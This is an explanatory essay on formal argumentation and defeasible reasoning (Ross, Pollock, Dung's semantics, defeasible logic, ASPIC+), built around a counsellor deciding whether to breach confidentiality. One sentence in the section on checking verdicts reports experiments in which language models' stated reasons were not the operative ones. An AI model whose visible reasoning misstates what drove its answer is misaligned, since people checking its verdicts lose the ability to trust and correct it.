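# Formal argumentation and machine moral reasoning: can it be made defeasible and checkable?

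## What do "defeasible" and "checkable" mean for a moral conclusion?

Formal argumentation theory is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that studies how reasons support and defeat one another. Researchers write each reason as an argument, record which arguments attack which, and compute which conclusions still stand. The field grew out of work on everyday reasoning, in which people can withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception and restore it if the exception turns out to be unfounded. Some researchers now want to apply the theory to moral reasoning, including that of machines.

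A machine's moral conclusion is *defeasible* if the present information supports it but new information may require us to withdraw it. *Checkable* is a looser term that can mean any of four different things.

Language models make the question pressing because they give fluent moral reasons for their answers, whether or not the reasons are good. Developers also ask them to weigh considerations case by case. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer judgement to strict rules, but concede that relying on judgement sacrifices some predictability, transparency and "evaluability".

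### Why added premises cannot undo a deduction

An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion is true in every possible situation in which all its premises are true. Adding premises cannot make a valid argument invalid, because the conclusion is already true in every situation where the original premises are true. Logicians call this property monotony. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), if φ follows from a set of premises Σ, then φ also follows from Σ ∪ Σ′, whatever Σ′ contains. Someone who doubts the conclusion of a valid argument can therefore reject it only by denying a premise.

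In most reasoning outside mathematics, new information can undo a conclusion even though the original premises are still true. A sensible person who knows that birds usually fly and is told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they drop the inference. A logic that allows for this is *non-monotonic*.

Writing the exceptions into a rule ("all birds fly except penguins, kiwis and so on") makes ordinary deduction work again only if the list is complete, and a complete list would have to include exceptions that nobody has met yet and that nobody may be able to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* makes this point about scientific laws, and it applies to moral rules too. Even if the list were complete, a strict rule with twenty exceptions would yield no conclusion until somebody had established that none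 of them applied, and people often have to act before then. A defeasible rule supports a conclusion now, though that conclusion may have to be retracted later.

Not every moral rule has to be defeasible. Askell and colleagues prefer judgement but also set seven "hard constraints", such as never giving serious help to people who seek weapons capable of mass casualties. Like the conclusion of a valid deduction, these constraints are supposed to hold whatever further information arrives. Askell and colleagues even treat a persuasive argument for violating one as grounds for suspicion. They accept that keeping to the constraints will occasionally be a mistake, but only for a short list of extreme cases.

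### Ross on duties that other duties can outweigh

Someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, then finds that they could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Nearly everyone thinks they should break it, and W. D. Ross (1930) considered why in *The Right and the Good*.

Ross argued against two simpler theories. Kant's gives the wrong answer because it never allows breaking a promise to relieve distress. G. E. Moore's, on which the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, gives the right answer, but Ross thought it did so for the wrong reason. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that doing something else would produce 1,001 units for a person to whom one had promised nothing. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise for the extra unit, and Ross did not think that anyone would find this self-evident.

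Ross's own account rests on the idea of a *prima facie duty*. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of some morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and would be one's actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. The list in the book runs to fidelity to promises, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, and Ross did not claim that it was complete. (Working professions still use much of this vocabulary. Fidelity, justice, beneficence and nonmaleficence all appear among the fundamental principles in the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014).)

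Ross used a triangle to draw the contrast with deduction. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it. Prima facie rightness is similar, because if an act fulfils a promise, that counts in its favour whatever else one learns. In logical terms, it is monotonic. Actual rightness is nonmonotonic because it depends on the whole nature of the act, so learning more can change the verdict.

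Ross thought there was no general method for getting from the duties to a verdict. We study the situation until one duty seems more pressing than the others, and the result is only a "considered opinion". He compared this to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole, which nobody does by deducing it from the poem's particular beauties and defects. The lack of a general method is a problem for anyone who wants to compute moral verdicts.

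### Pollock's two kinds of defeat

Ross explained why moral verdicts can change but left the structure of the change rather vague. The philosopher John Pollock supplied much of that structure in *Defeasible Reasoning*, though he was writing about beliefs rather than duties. In his example, a person has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not. His statement is a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still be right by accident, but his statement is no longer a reason to believe that some swans are not white. Pollock calls Simon's remark an *undercutting* defeater because it attacks the inference from "Herbert says so" to "it is so" without denying either the premise or the conclusion.

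Rebutting is mutual, since each argument is a reason against the other's conclusion. Undercutting goes only one way, so Simon's remark damages Herbert's testimony without being damaged in return. Once Herbert's testimony is undercut, the original conclusion about swans is reasonable again, which later researchers call *reinstatement*.

### The counsellor and the message

One small moral case illustrates all of this. A counsellor's client has written an alarming message about his neighbour. Four considerations come up, one after another.

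- (A) The counsellor should keep her client's confidence, because she promised.
- (B) She should warn his neighbour, because he wrote that he would hurt her.
- (C) The message was a line from a play he is rehearsing.
- (D) The theatre says he is in no play.

Given only A, she should say nothing. When B is added, she should warn the neighbour. C provides an innocent explanation for the message, so she should keep the confidence. D removes that explanation, so she should again warn the neighbour. The verdict has changed three times, although it remained true throughout that she had made the promise and that he had written the message.

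| What she knows | What the newest argument attacks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Keep the confidence |
| A, B | The conclusion of A (rebutting) | Warn |
| A, B, C | The step in B from his words to a real threat (undercutting) | Keep the confidence |
| A, B, C, D | The premise of C, that there is a play (undermining) | Warn |

Arguments A and B rebut each other, and their form does not settle which should prevail. Pollock thought that when arguments for conflicting beliefs tie, one should withhold judgement, as when one reliable person says it is raining outside and another says it is not. The counsellor cannot really do that, because if she withholds judgement and does nothing, she has in effect kept the confidence. Preferring the more specific rule, as when "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly", does not help either, because a threat is not a special kind of promise. Moving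 from A to B therefore requires a *priority* of B over A, which has to come from outside the logic.

Counsellors have such a priority in writing. In a 2026 draft of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics*, the requirement of confidentiality lapses when disclosure is needed to protect people from "serious and foreseeable harm". Until 2005 the test was "clear and imminent danger". Michael Kocet told Counseling Today (2006) that the task force behind the change wanted to cover broader circumstances and that the legal language of the *Tarasoff* ruling had influenced the change. That case concerned a complaint that nobody had warned Tatiana Tarasoff's family that a psychotherapy patient was a danger to her. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists have a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously endangers. The new wording can reverse the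 verdict, because a threat to hurt the neighbour next spring might be foreseeable without being imminent. In that case B beats A under the later code and loses to it under the earlier one.

B and C also defeat their targets in different senses, though the verdicts alone don't show this. When B prevails over A, the promise still counts for something. Ross observed that a person who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction and owes the other party some amends. Similarly, under the American Counseling Association draft, the counsellor should, as far as possible, tell the client before she discloses anything, and should reveal only what is essential. C, by contrast, leaves its target with no weight. If the message was a line from a play, it gives the counsellor not even a weak reason to warn the neighbour.

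Philosophers have long objected to confusing outweighed reasons with defeasible ones. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, a 2024 paper that restates Ross's duties as weighted reasons for and against an action, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit note that an outweighed reason keeps its force, so being outweighed is not the same as being defeasible. An undercutter, by contrast, reduces a reason's weight to nothing in their model. Ross's term "prima facie" invites the same confusion because it suggests a first impression that may prove illusory. He apologised for the phrase, since the duties it names are real features of the situation. In the counsellor's case, the promise is prima facie in Ross's sense, whereas the threat, once C is known, turns out to have been prima facie only in the ordinary sense.

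How much weight C deserves depends on who vouches for it. If the only evidence for the play is the client's word, the counsellor might reasonably stay on her guard. Askell and colleagues make the same point with another example. A model should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but not if the user wants the knife to kill a sister. If the second user then claims to be joking, the model may remain wary for the rest of the conversation.

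D raises the same issue from the other side, since it sets the theatre's word against the client's. The table rests on the assumption that the theatre is the better source on who is in its plays. Given that assumption, nothing attacks D, so D stands and defeats C. This leaves B without a working attacker, and B defeats A by the priority. D only puts B back where it was before C. It does not show that the client is dangerous, since he may have copied the line from somewhere else. One could argue that a client who invents a play has given the counsellor a fresh reason to worry, but that would be a fifth argument, outside the four-step version.

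### Four ways to check the verdict

Suppose that a machine goes through A to D and concludes that the counsellor should warn the neighbour. Someone who wants to check it could be asking any of these questions:

1. Does the conclusion follow from the encoded arguments?
2. Does the encoding match the text?
3. Did this argument produce the verdict?
4. Are the premises and priorities morally right?

Whether the conclusion *follows* can be computed, and everyone who starts from the same arguments, attacks, priority and rule for deciding which arguments stand will get the same answer. In the preface to *Computational Models of Argument*, Toni, Polberg and colleagues (2022) trace the systematic study of such calculations from Pollock's 1987 work to Phan Minh Dung's 1995 abstract frameworks, on which much of the later field builds.

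A program can calculate correctly from a wrong *encoding*. Suppose someone formalises C as a rebuttal, "so she should not warn the neighbour", instead of an undercutter. B and C now directly conflict. If the formal version also ranks any reason to prevent harm above any reason for silence, B survives C, and the program recommends a warning even though the message was a line from a play. The mistake is in the translation from English into the formalism, and only someone who reads both will find it.

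When a program computes its verdict from the encoded arguments, there is little question whether the argument *produced* the verdict, since the verdict has no other source. Alcaraz and colleagues count this transparency as the main advantage of writing moral information down in symbols, and the need to foresee every contextual factor by hand as the drawback. Systems that learn from data pick up complex moral information without hand-coding, but it is unclear what they have learned. A language model might state A to D correctly but have arrived at "warn" because violent wording pushes it that way, in which case C would have had no effect on its verdict. Askell and colleagues want Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but experiments have found models whose stated reasons were not the operative ones.

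Success on the other three questions does not settle the *moral* one. In the counsellor's case, the verdict depends almost entirely on the priority of B over A, which a program takes as an input. If Ross was right that no principle leads from the duties to the verdict, somebody must still form a considered opinion, which the priority then records. A critic who believes that broken confidences keep dangerous people away from counselling could accept the computation, the encoding and the honesty of the explanation, and still reject the answer. The formal version does at least show that critic which item to dispute.

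## How does an abstract argumentation framework decide which arguments stand?

A reader can follow the counsellor's four arguments by intuition, but a program needs a rule that also works for larger sets, such as forty arguments. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave several such rules. Each depends only on which arguments attack which, regardless of what the arguments are about.

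### Dung's definitions

An *argumentation framework* is a pair (AR, attacks). AR is a set of arguments, and "attacks" is a relation between them, so that attacks(B, A) means that B attacks A. On paper this is a directed graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. A *semantics* is a rule that picks out sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together, and each such set is an *extension*. Dung starts from three ideas:

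- A set S is *conflict-free* if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S *defends* an argument if S attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

An admissible set is a position that someone could hold in a debate without contradicting themselves and with an answer to every objection. The empty set always qualifies, because a person who asserts nothing has nothing to defend. Dung therefore adds conditions that select among the admissible sets:

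- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that does not fit inside any larger admissible set.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which is contained in every complete extension, and at least one preferred extension. It may have no stable extension. Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete.

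### Finding the grounded extension

Dung finds the grounded extension with a function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. F(∅) contains the arguments that nothing attacks, since they need no defence. F(F(∅)) adds the arguments that those defend. In a finite framework, repeatedly applying F eventually adds no new arguments, and the resulting set is the grounded extension.

Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, approached the same semantics through three labels. An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out, *out* if at least one attacker is in, and *undecided* otherwise. The labellings that obey these conditions match the complete extensions one to one. To find the grounded labelling, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, give a procedure that anyone can carry out by hand:

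1. Label "in" every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Label "out" every argument that an "in" argument attacks.
3. Label "in" every remaining argument whose attackers are all "out".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add no new labels.
5. Label whatever is left "undecided".

### The counsellor's case with one-way attacks

In the counsellor's case, A is the promise of confidentiality, B is the threat to the neighbour, C is the claim that the message came from a play, and D is the theatre's denial. Suppose B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C, with no attacks in the other direction.

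When A is the only argument, nothing attacks it, so it is in. When B is added, B is in and A is out. When C is added, C is in and B is out. A then has no attacker that is in, so it is in again, which is called reinstatement. When D is added, D is in and C is out, so B is in again and A is out. The extension is {D, B}, and the counsellor should warn the neighbour.

Dung proved that a finite framework without cycles of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable, so all of his semantics agree here. The procedure leaves an argument undecided only if none of its attackers is in and at least one is undecided. That attacker must then have an undecided attacker of its own, and so on. In a finite graph, following these attackers backwards eventually leads to an argument already visited, which completes a cycle. A finite framework without cycles therefore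 has no undecided arguments.

### The same case with a mutual attack

The arrow runs only from B to A because preventing harm has already been given priority over keeping a confidence. Without that priority, A and B would attack each other.

| Arguments present | One-way attacks: the only extension | A and B attack each other: grounded | A and B attack each other: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} | {A} |
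| A, B | {B} | ∅ | {A} and {B} |
| A, B, C | {C, A} | {C, A} | {C, A} |
| A, B, C, D | {D, B} | {D} | {D, A} and {D, B} |

As long as C stands, it disables B and leaves A unopposed. D then disables C, so the counsellor again faces the conflict between A and B. The labelling procedure marks D in and C out, then stops, because A can be in only if B is out, which in turn requires A to be in.

Preferred extensions can accept more arguments than the grounded extension because they let an argument help defend itself. In {D, B}, D attacks C, and B defends itself against A by attacking it in return. Baroni and colleagues show that the grounded extension does not allow this. Each of its members must have a defence that leads back to arguments that nothing attacks.

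The result is right, given what the graph contains. Dung's example of a mutual attack concerns Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican. The same graph, two dots joined by two arrows, represents both this puzzle and a conflict between keeping a promise and saving a life, and it doesn't rank either argument above the other.

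*On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (Amgoud and Cayrol, 1998) supplies the missing ranking as a preference ordering over arguments. An attack fails if its target is strictly preferred to the attacker. The remaining attacks, called *defeats*, form a new graph to which Dung's definitions apply. If B is preferred to A, the arrow from A to B disappears, leaving only the arrow from B to A, as in the one-way version.

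Preferences can, however, lead the program to accept arguments that conflict. Suppose someone reasons that a possible threat to life outranks any excuse, and so prefers B to C as well. C's undercutting attack on B then fails. Since B never attacked C, no arrow connects them any longer. Until D arrives, the program accepts both C, that the message was a line from a play, and B, that the message is a reason to warn the neighbour. Amgoud and Cayrol give an abstract example of the same effect, in which preferences cancel two attacks and all three arguments are accepted together.

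### Abstaining, or permitting either

Grounded semantics leaves the counsellor's conflict undecided, but a counsellor who does nothing still keeps the confidence. A machine that uses grounded semantics for practical questions therefore needs a rule for what to do when arguments are undecided, and in a hard case that rule determines the outcome. Referring undecided cases to a supervisor would be a reasonable rule, but it would also be a moral policy that the semantics does not supply.

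The two extensions under preferred semantics could mean that both acts are permissible, that one act is right but the graph lacks the information to identify it, or that the counsellor faces a real dilemma and will wrong someone whatever she does. The formalism represents these very different moral situations identically.

Researchers use two standards to turn several extensions into a single answer for each argument. An argument is *sceptically* accepted if it belongs to every extension and *credulously* accepted if it belongs to at least one. Under preferred semantics, D is sceptically accepted, while A and B are each accepted only credulously. A program that reported credulous acceptance one argument at a time would list both keeping the confidence and warning as acceptable for the counsellor, although no extension contains both arguments.

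Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can still include arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. Suppose the client says his message was a line from a play, while his brother says it was a lyric from a song. These explanations exclude each other, so they attack each other, but either would undercut the threat. Suppose also that the priority is back in force, so B attacks A but A does not attack B. One preferred extension contains the play and A, and the other contains the song and A. A is therefore sceptically accepted, although the grounded labelling leaves every argument undecided. Researchers call this *floating reinstatement*, because A has a different defender in each extension and the two defenders cannot both stand. The philosopher John Horty reported that most of the people he showed an example of such a conclusion were suspicious of it. They would have good reason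 to be suspicious here, since the conflict between the two excuses may well mean that neither is true.

### Cycles of odd length

A mutual attack is a cycle of two arguments, and cycles of three behave differently. Suppose a theatre's director says the stage manager is unreliable, the stage manager says the box office is unreliable, and the box office says the director is unreliable. Accepting the director's word requires a defence against the box office. Only the stage manager attacks the box office, and the director attacks the stage manager. Each argument in the ring likewise attacks the only argument that could defend it. The only admissible set is therefore the empty set, so all three arguments are undecided even under preferred semantics, and no stable extension exists. In a ring of four, arguments on opposite sides defend each other, so there are two preferred extensions.

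Dung argued that a knowledge base can be accurate and still have no stable solution, whereas many logic programmers used to think that such a knowledge base must contain a bug. His example is a love triangle in which p1 loves p2, p2 loves p3 and p3 loves p1. No marriage among the three would last, so an accurate description of their situation has no stable solution.

Some later researchers found it odd that so much depends on whether a ring has three members or four. One alternative, called CF2, divides the graph into groups whose members can all reach one another along the arrows. It then works through the groups and chooses within each a conflict-free set that is as large as possible. A ring of three gets three extensions, each with one member. However, CF2 drops the requirement of defence, so one of its extensions contains the director's word even though nobody has answered the box office.

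### How hard the computation is

The grounded procedure is fast because each repetition labels at least one more argument until the procedure stops. Preferred semantics can require a search through sets of arguments, and twenty arguments already form about a million sets. Paul Dunne reviews the proven results on this difficulty in a talk printed in *Computational Models of Argument*. Deciding whether an argument belongs to some admissible set is NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres showed this by turning logical formulas into graphs. One argument stands for the formula, others for its clauses, and others for each basic statement and its negation. The arrows ensure that the first argument is acceptable exactly when some assignment of true and false to the basic statements makes the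 formula true. Since every admissible set lies inside a preferred extension, the result also covers credulous acceptance under preferred semantics.

Sceptical acceptance is harder still to decide. An argument belongs to every preferred extension exactly when every admissible set is contained in an admissible set that includes the argument. A solver must therefore check, for every admissible set, whether such a containing set exists. This problem is complete for Π₂, a class one level above NP.

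Dunne warns against choosing the grounded semantics for its speed, because it accepts no arguments unless at least one is unattacked. A proof of NP-completeness also doesn't mean that typical cases are slow. The counsellor's case has only four arguments and sixteen possible sets, so it is easy to compute under any of these semantics. The complexity results would start to matter for a machine that gathered hundreds of considerations with many mutual attacks.

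### Do people accept reinstated arguments?

In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) showed 20 people in Dubai short arguments in English. One argument was that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. Participants then saw an attacking argument (someone changed the battery today, so it works) and a defending one (the garage was closed today, so nobody changed it). At each stage they rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Over six such sets, the average rating was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the defence. The defence reinstated the argument, but its rating recovered only about 60% of what it had lost. Dung's semantics can't represent this partial recovery, because it treats a reinstated argument as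 fully accepted.

A second study with 47 people found that simple and floating reinstatement restored confidence about equally well. This counts against grounded semantics, under which floating reinstatement should not work. Rahwan and colleagues also concluded that software that argues with people may do better not to raise an objection, even one it can answer. A machine giving moral advice ought to ignore this recommendation, though it may be sound for persuasion.

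The experiment assumed that its attacks ran one way. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, tested this and found that only 17% of students and 44% of researchers in the field read those attacks as one-way. Most thought they ran in both directions. Cramer and Guillaume then chose clearer materials and gave 130 students in Luxembourg sets of three to five arguments. Each student judged every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed the answers in a small group, and then gave a final individual judgement.

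Most students reinstated the argument in the simple case. For floating reinstatement, Cramer and Guillaume compared final judgements on the two arguments that preferred and grounded semantics treat differently. When the arguments concerned scientific publications, preferred semantics predicted 100% of the judgements and grounded semantics 0%. When they concerned a calculation tool, the figures were 97.5% and 2.5%, and for news reports they were 67.5% and 27.5%. One of the news reports was that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and the students may have been judging its plausibility as much as the structure of the dispute. Another test used three arguments that attacked one another in a ring. All three also attacked a fourth argument, which attacked a fifth. Where CF2 differed from the other two semantics, it predicted 56% of the judgements and they predicted 12%. This test used only one set of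 arguments and 25 students.

In a follow-up, *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), Cramer and Guillaume tested twelve larger graphs. This time grounded semantics predicted the answers better than preferred semantics did, according to the analysis in *SCF2* (2019), a report that proposes a variant of CF2. Among the 27 participants who answered coherently but did not follow grounded semantics, the majority agreed with CF2 on all but one of the graphs, which contained a ring of six arguments. People do not seem to share a single semantics, and some may fall back on grounded semantics, the more cautious one, when the graph is complicated.

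The partial recovery is robust. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the Dubai experiment online and analysed answers from 103 people. Ratings averaged 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after reinstatement. They also added a moral example, in which animals' right to be left unharmed supports a ban on animal testing, and its ratings were similar to the rest. Showing all the arguments at once should have removed the surprise of an objection, but it did not raise the ratings. This counts against one explanation for the shortfall, that hearing an objection prompts people to think of others. If many participants read the attacks as mutual, the shortfall may not conflict with Dung's theory, because the theory would then accept the first argument only credulously.

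Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues also question what such experiments could establish. People are bad at reasoning about probabilities, but nobody revises probability theory to match them. Similarly, a theory of how people ought to weigh arguments need not match how they actually weigh them. The experiments are more useful for deciding how to present a result, because a person checking a machine's reasoning must be able to follow it.

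### What the graph leaves out

One example Cramer and Guillaume used for floating reinstatement is a dispute over whether amylase is an enzyme. An old encyclopaedia says it is, but a 2006 article says it is not. Two later laboratory studies correct the article by finding that amylase is an enzyme, but one finds it biologically active and the other inactive. Despite this contradiction, the studies agree on the point at issue, so it is sensible to accept that amylase is an enzyme. The example of the client with a play and a song has the same graph, but there the contradiction is a reason to doubt both stories. Any semantics that depends only on the arrows must treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

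A defender of Dung can reply that the fault lies with whoever drew the second graph, who left out the argument that a man with two incompatible excuses is probably covering something up. This argument attacks both excuses. Once it is added, the excuses are out, the threat is in and the counsellor should warn the neighbour. *Minimal defence*, by Cayrol, Doutre and colleagues, states that the method works if one accepts that the graph contains all the information needed. But the graph does not show the risks of using an argument, and Dung's definitions treat all defending arguments alike. In the paper's example, a prosecutor has a witness whose testimony against the mafia would win the case but put the witness in danger, so the prosecutor will want to use it only as a last resort. The counsellor has a similar problem with D, since asking the theatre may reveal that the man is her client.

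Because the framework is abstract, the theorem about graphs without cycles applies equally to promises, enzymes and marriages, and needs to be proved only once. Dunne adds that anyone who wants to see inside an argument can replace its single dot with several that spell out the detail. But Baroni and colleagues, who have done much to develop the theory, call it an oversimplification to treat the framework as a complete account of argument. They place it in the middle of a longer process, after a step that constructs the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, for instance from rules, and before a step that draws the conclusions.

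## How do rules with exceptions and priorities generate arguments?

In the counsellor's case, a person listed the arguments and drew the attacks between them. Two formalisms, defeasible logic and ASPIC+, start from written rules instead. Defeasible logic derives conclusions directly from the rules, while ASPIC+ builds every argument the rules allow, works out the attacks, and applies Dung's semantics to the resulting graph.

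### The ingredients of defeasible logic

Donald Nute introduced defeasible logic in the 1980s, and Grigoris Antoniou, David Billington, Guido Governatori and Michael Maher developed much of its theory. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, gives it five ingredients:

- *Facts* are statements beyond dispute, such as "Tweety is an emu".
- *Strict rules*, written with →, admit no exceptions (emus are birds).
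- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, hold unless something defeats them (birds typically fly).
- *Blocking rules*, written with ⇝, can prevent a conclusion but cannot establish one. If an animal is heavy, that is no proof that it can't fly, but it may be enough to stop us concluding that it can.
- A *superiority relation*, written with >, gives one rule priority over another. It must not run in a circle.

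Because facts are beyond dispute, "he is rehearsing a play" cannot be one in the counsellor's case, since the theatre is going to dispute it. The fact is only that the client claims it. The encoding therefore needs a rule that leads from his claim to the rehearsal, and another that leads from the theatre's denial to the opposite:

- r1: promised ⇒ silent
- r2: message ⇒ danger
- r3: danger ⇒ ¬silent
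- r4: rehearsing ⇝ ¬danger
- r5: client's claim ⇒ rehearsing
- r6: theatre's denial ⇒ ¬rehearsing
- Priorities: r3 > r1 and r6 > r5

The sign ¬ means "not", so r3 tells the counsellor to warn the neighbour if there is a danger.

### Deriving the verdict

A statement is *definitely* provable if it follows from facts and strict rules alone. Any other statement q is *defeasibly* provable if it meets three conditions:

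1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q is applicable, which means that everything to the left of its arrow is defeasibly provable.
2. ¬q is not definitely provable.
3. Every rule for ¬q, including blocking rules, fails in one of two ways. Either something to the left of its arrow is demonstrably unprovable, or an applicable strict or defeasible rule for q has priority over it.

The facts arrive one at a time, as before.

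| Newest fact | Is he rehearsing? | Is there a danger? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | No proof | No proof | Silent, because only r1 is applicable |
| The message | No proof | Yes, by r2 | Warn, because r3 has priority over r1 |
| The client's claim | Yes, by r5 | No proof, because r4 blocks r2 | Silent, because r3 is no longer applicable |
| The theatre's denial | No, because r6 has priority over r5 | Yes, by r2 | Warn, because r3 has priority over r1 |

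In the third row, neither "danger" nor "¬danger" is provable, which is the right result for an undercutter.

Suppose the counsellor trusts the client and the theatre equally, so that r6 no longer has priority over r5. Then neither "rehearsing" nor its opposite is provable. But r4 can block "danger" only if "rehearsing" is provable, so "danger" is provable again and the verdict is still to warn. Researchers call this *ambiguity blocking*, because a disputed statement counts as unproved and casts no doubt on later conclusions. Under grounded semantics, however, if the client's argument and the theatre's attack each other and neither has priority, both are undecided, and so are the arguments for warning and for silence.

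Under ambiguity blocking, a tie counts against whichever rule needs the disputed statement, regardless of the stakes. It is therefore not a precaution, though it looks like a sensible one when a life may be at stake. If the tie concerned whether the client had written the message at all, "message" would be unprovable, r2 would not be applicable, and the verdict would be silence.

Rules that support the same conclusion can also jointly defeat the rules against it. In Maher's example, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which suggests that it is a mammal, but it lays eggs and has a bill, which suggests that it isn't. The monotreme rule has priority over the egg-laying rule, and the fur rule has priority over the bill rule. Neither supporting rule has priority over both opposing rules, but "mammal" is still provable because each opposing rule is overridden by one of the supporting rules.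 The strengths of rules on the same side do not add up, however, so if r3 has priority over each of ten minor reasons for silence, it prevails over all ten together.

### Why the computation is fast

Maher proves that a program can compute all the conclusions of a propositional theory in time proportional to the number of symbols in it. The rules of a propositional theory contain no variables, so they concern this client and not clients in general. The program first rewrites the theory without priorities or blocking rules, which lengthens it by at most a constant factor. It then deletes each statement it proves from the left side of every rule, and deletes every rule that depends on a statement it has shown to be unprovable. When a rule has nothing left before its arrow, it supplies a tentative reason for its conclusion, and the program checks the status of the opposite conclusion. The total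 time is proportional to the theory's length because the program deletes each item at most once and each check takes a fixed time.

Sceptical reasoning in default logic, an older formalism, is at least as hard as deciding sceptical acceptance under Dung's preferred semantics. Variables also increase computation time. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) reports linear time for the propositional version of a related logic but exponential time for arbitrary theories.

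The program is fast partly because it treats only ¬q as conflicting with q. A priority between two rules therefore has no effect unless their conclusions are exact opposites. If someone writes r3 as "danger ⇒ warn" instead of "danger ⇒ ¬silent" and changes nothing else, the rules no longer conflict, and the program recommends both silence and a warning.

### How ASPIC+ builds and attacks arguments

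ASPIC+ grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes it as a framework for specifying systems, because users choose their own language, rules, premises and preferences. Premises are either *axioms*, which cannot be attacked, or *ordinary premises*, which can.

Every premise is an argument by itself. If several arguments have conclusions that match the left side of a rule, then those arguments and the rule together form a larger argument for the rule's conclusion. The result is a tree with premises at the bottom, and the smaller arguments inside it are its *subarguments*. Let the promise and the message be axioms, and let "rehearsing" and "¬rehearsing" be ordinary premises that rest on the word of the client and of the theatre. The four familiar arguments then look like this:

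- A: promised ⇒ silent
- B: message ⇒ danger ⇒ ¬silent
- C: rehearsing ⇒ "r2 does not apply"
- D: ¬rehearsing

The conclusion of C is about a rule. ASPIC+ allows this because each defeasible rule can have a name in the language, and other arguments can use that name.

In ASPIC+, a rebuttal can target the conclusion of any defeasible rule in an argument, not only the last one. Arguments A and B rebut each other's final conclusions. Argument C undercuts the first step of B, and argument D undermines C's ordinary premise. No attack can target a strict step, because its conclusion must hold if its premises do.

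Preferences determine which attacks are defeats. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the attacker is strictly weaker than the subargument it targets. For example, an argument that the neighbour is in no danger is compared only with "message ⇒ danger", so the strength of the duty to warn does not matter. D and the premise of C undermine each other, so D prevails only if the user ranks the theatre's word above the client's.

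An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of preferences. This avoids a problem in Amgoud and Cayrol's approach, where a preference could lead the program to accept both B and C. Modgil and Prakken (2018) argue in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so a further preference for drawing it would contradict the undercutter. Someone who distrusts C should instead attack C with another argument.

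Yu and Lu (2024) disagree in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, which adapts ASPIC+ to explain the legal side of design decisions for autonomous vehicles. They regard an attack that succeeds regardless of preferences as groundless in law, and would replace an undercutter with a rule that supports the opposite conclusion and rests on a higher-ranking principle. Somebody would then have to justify every exception, which is an advantage. But in the counsellor's case the replacement rule would conclude that the neighbour is not in danger, and a line from a play can't establish that.

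### The last link and the weakest link

Users normally rank rules and premises, but whether one argument defeats another depends on a ranking of whole arguments. ASPIC+ offers two standard ways to derive this ranking from the users' ranking, and the choice between them can determine what the counsellor should do.

Suppose we know only the promise and the message. "Message ⇒ danger" is the weakest rule, since people often write alarming things they don't mean. "Promised ⇒ silent" is in the middle, and "danger ⇒ ¬silent" is the strongest.

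The *last-link* principle compares the last defeasible rule in each argument. B ends with the strongest rule and A with the middle one, so B defeats A and the counsellor should warn the neighbour. The *weakest-link* principle considers every defeasible rule in each argument. B contains the weakest of the three rules, so it is weaker than A and the counsellor should stay silent. Both calculations use the same facts, rules and ranking.

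The weakest-link principle also requires a choice of how to compare the rules in two arguments. On the usual "elitist" comparison, B is weaker than A if some rule in B ranks below every rule in A. Modgil and Prakken also define a "democratic" comparison, on which B is weaker if every rule in B ranks below some rule in A. B's strongest rule does not rank below any rule in A, so B is no longer weaker. Instead, A is weaker than B, and the verdict changes to warning.

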